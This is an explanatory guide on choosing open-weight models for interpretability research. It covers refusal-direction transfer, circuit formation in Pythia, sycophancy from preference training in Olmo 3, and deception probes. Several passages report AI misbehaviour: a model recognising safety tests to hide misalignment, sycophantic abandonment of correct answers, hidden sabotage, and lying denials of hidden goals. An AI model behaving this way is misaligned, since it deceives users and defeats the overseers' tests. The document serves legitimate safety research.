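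Some results from small models carry over to larger ones. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, ran pairs of chat models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's residual stream to the other's. They used the map to transfer a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3.1 70B, the direction transferred from Llama 3.2 1B had 101% of the effect of the larger model's own direction.

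However, the map has to be fitted on the right kind of text. Across 100 pairs of models, transferred directions had 54% of the native effect when the team fitted the map on ordinary questions, and 2% when the team used only school mathematics problems. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the ordinary questions raised the effect from 54% to 102%. The result is also weak evidence that models share circuits, since two models can share a direction but compute it with different components.

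### The case for representative models

Small models lack many of the behaviours that safety researchers care about. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but only because it had become good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. GPT-2 small can't recognise a safety test, so nobody could have done this study on it. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said such work had only recently become possible, because it needed much more capable models.

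Sharkey and colleagues warn against studying only what is easy to see. They also describe an ideal model for the field to share, which would be open, cheap and representative of many systems, with public training data, a repeatable training process and several seeds. GPT-2 meets only some of these criteria. Being cheap also conflicts with being representative, which explains much of the disagreement over which model to use.

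In September 2025, Nanda recommended Qwen3 as the default family in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*. Qwen3 comes in many sizes, can answer with or without written reasoning, and consists mostly of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. He called Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 decent non-reasoning alternatives, and still suggested GPT-2 small for practising techniques. The guide still had its September 2025 date in July 2026, and it doesn't cover the newer Qwen3.5 or Gemma 4. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, lists sparse autoencoders by independent researchers for both of these models and for both sizes of Olmo 3.

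A small model is a better choice than a large one for developing a method or watching a simple mechanism form, but a poor choice for explaining a behaviour it doesn't have.

### A procedure for choosing

A researcher can narrow the options by asking four questions in this order:

1. **Can the model do the task at all?** Test the smallest candidates first, with several wordings. If a model does no better than chance, there is no successful mechanism to find. In the study by Armstrong and colleagues, a direction for picking correct answers barely helped the two smallest models on science questions, though it helped every larger one.
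2. **Which released materials does the question need?** Final weights alone aren't enough for a question about when or why a mechanism formed.
3. **How many sizes, seeds and families does the claim require?** This depends on whether the claim is about one training recipe, the effect of size or language models in general. The previous section describes the comparisons for each.
4. **What fits the budget?** If the full design costs too much, it is usually better to make a narrower claim than to drop the controls.

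Cost comes last because even a cheap model wastes money if it fails one of the first three tests. Venkatesh would also favour models whose attention heads share keys and values, but the evidence for this is too weak to determine the choice of model.

### Storage, memory and money

Most developers release weights in a 16-bit format, which takes two bytes per parameter:

storage in gigabytes = 2 × billions of parameters × number of checkpoints

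| Download | Calculation | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| One 8B model | 2 × 8 | 16 GB |
| One 70B model | 2 × 70 | 140 GB |
| Pythia 410M, all 154 checkpoints | 2 × 0.41 × 154 | 126 GB |
| The same for all ten seeds | 2 × 0.41 × 154 × 10 | 1.26 TB |
| Pythia 12B, all 154 checkpoints | 2 × 12 × 154 | 3.7 TB |

Few studies need every checkpoint on disk at once. A script can download a 12B checkpoint, measure it and delete it before fetching the next, so the disk never holds more than 24 GB of weights. Storing twenty well-chosen checkpoints instead would take 480 GB.

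The weights also have to fit in a processor's memory, with room left for activations. Armstrong and colleagues ran their two largest models at four bits per weight, which cuts a 70B model from 140 GB to about 35 GB but slightly changes its activations. Mixture-of-experts models need more memory than dense models of similar speed, because the processor normally has to hold every expert. The 26B Gemma 4 model needs 52 GB.

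Saved activations can take up more space than the model. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so saving the stream after every layer takes about 0.26 MB per token, or 262 GB for a million tokens. Saving it after only one layer takes about 8 GB for the same million tokens.

Training costs far more than measurement. MATS (2026), a research fellowship in AI safety, offered its autumn fellows $8,000 a month for computing, or about $18,000 over ten weeks. A fellow from an earlier round writes in *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* that the standard budget was then $1,000 a week, but that a few people running reinforcement learning experiments spent over $40,000 in three months.

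### When does a grammatical circuit form?

A researcher might want to know when a model develops the circuit for subject–verb agreement, which makes it continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found agreement circuits even in Pythia 70M, a tiny model.

The question requires checkpoints and several seeds, which suggests using Pythia. The best size is probably 410M, the largest with ten seeds. The smallest Pythia models get worse at predicting text late in training, so a late change in their circuits could result from that decline.

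Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) made this choice in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* and added Pythia 1B. They counted a pair of sentences as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject. Every model scored below 2% at step 512, but the median 410M run scored 96.9% by step 2,000.

The circuit kept changing after that. In the 1B model, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number at first, but by step 18,000 head 13.7 had become the most important. In each of the 410M runs, the three most important heads at the end of training were not the same three as at step 2,000. The number of neurons needed at the subject also tended to fall. A study of only the 1B model's final weights would have found head 13.7 but missed the earlier role of the layer 15 heads.

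The results also depended on the seed. In seeds 3 and 4, the number of neurons rose again late in training, when sudden increases in loss damaged those two runs. A researcher who had studied only seed 3 might have concluded that agreement circuits normally grow late in training.

The final 1B circuit has only eighteen neurons and one attention head, 13.7, but accounts for most of the behaviour. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages reduced the model's average preference for the right verb, measured as a difference in log-probability, from 3.48 to 0.76, a drop of 78%. However, there is only one standard 1B run, and one head may have been enough because that model has just eight heads per layer, each unusually large.

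A good plan would therefore use about 20 checkpoints from each of the ten 410M runs (164 GB in total) and analyse the two damaged runs separately. The denser rerun of the 160M model would show how the circuit first appears, and Ai2's rerun of early training in OLMo 2 1B would provide a second model family.

### Which post-training stage introduces flattery?

A researcher studying flattery first has to define it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for example, has separate tests for agreeing with a user's opinions and for social sycophancy. The researcher might, for instance, want to know when a model starts to give up correct answers because a user disagrees.

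The study needs a model that can answer factual questions in conversation, with a released checkpoint and training data for every training stage. Pythia has had no post-training, and most open-weight releases include only the base and final models. Olmo 3 7B Instruct meets all of these requirements.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* lists four checkpoints: the base model and the models after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned Think model, from which Ai2 trained Instruct, is worth adding as a fifth. Together, the five take up about 70 GB.

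In this model, preference training appears to be the main cause of sycophantic agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of such agreement more than doubled at that stage and stayed high after reinforcement learning.

The reason for Olmo 3's sycophancy is harder to find. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) searched the preference data with probes and language-model judges and found almost no sign of sycophancy. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced the model's sycophancy only slightly. The cause may be which models wrote the replies. Usually a large Qwen model wrote the preferred reply and a small Qwen model wrote the rejected one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data* trained 15 models on replies from different pairs of models. The more sycophantic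 the model behind the preferred replies was relative to the one behind the rejected replies, the more sycophantic the trained model became. Researchers could test this idea on Olmo 3 because Ai2 published how it made the data.

Results from one lineage can't support a general claim about preference training, since Yao, Parihar and colleagues found opposite effects in OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. Tülu 3 is a good second model to add, and SmolLM3 a third. Yao, Parihar and colleagues also cite a study that found a direction for sycophancy very early in Olmo 3's pretraining. This is another reason to make Olmo 3 the main model, since Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1, whose pretraining checkpoints aren't public. If money allows, the researcher can add the 32B and Think models, as *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) did.

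### Is a deception probe reliable in a current assistant?

Researchers outside Anthropic and OpenAI can't read the activations of Claude or GPT-6, so they need a recent open-weight chat model. A very small one could produce misleading results. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5 1.5B to separate lies from honest answers about geography, science and history. The probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on topics it hadn't trained on. But every lie came from a prompt that began "Let's play a fiction game", and every honest answer came from a short, direct question, so the probe may have learned to recognise the game prompt.

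A fair test needs cases where the researcher knows that the model believes its statement is false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept three kinds of evidence:

- The conversation contains the truth, for example in the output of a tool the model has just used.
- The model gives the true answer once the researcher removes whatever was pushing it to lie.
- The model's training required it to learn the fact.

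Researchers trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, mostly with lies of the first kind, and tested them on harder cases. On Qwen3.5 397B, the best probe detected hidden sabotage with an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the model's actions. In another test, two fine-tuned models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one was lying. A probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995, which no text monitor could do from the denial alone.

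A probe with scores this high can still be unreliable in everyday use. In the hidden-goal test, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. If one denial in 1,000 were a lie, a probe with those error rates would raise about 30 false alarms for every lie it caught.

The 397B model needs about 794 GB for its weights, so Qwen3.5 27B is a more practical choice. It needs 54 GB, is already a chat model, and has public sparse autoencoders. Gemma 4 31B, which needs 62 GB, could be the model from a second family. A smaller Qwen model is fine for debugging the code, but Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes worked better on larger models, so a poor result on a small model would be weak evidence that probes fail on a larger one.

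The researcher should also create the hidden goals in several ways, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend. To make a hard test with few resources, they suggest instilling the behaviour in one model with preference training, then training a different base model to imitate the first model's outputs.

### What a paper should report

"Pythia 14M" could refer to either of two models, because EleutherAI changed the files under that name in February 2026. A paper should give the full repository name, the checkpoint or branch, and the commit hash, a code that identifies one exact version of the files. The hash is needed because the owner can later replace the files in a branch. *Don't Blame The Preferences* gives the exact name of each checkpoint and the month in which they were checked. For SmolLM3, the name includes the branch, such as "it-SFT", because several training stages share one repository.

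Other details can change a result too:

- the numerical precision, especially if the researcher compressed the weights to four bits
- the chat template, the system prompt and whether the thinking mode was on
- the version of the training data, and whether any counts come from the full pool or the text the model actually read
- the seeds and checkpoints used, along with any left out and why
- the source and version of any sparse autoencoders

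The paper should also explain the choice of model, including how well each candidate did the task, which models the researcher tried and dropped, and what share of the prompts remained after filtering. If the researcher tried six models and reports only the one with the cleanest circuit, that circuit will look more typical than it is.
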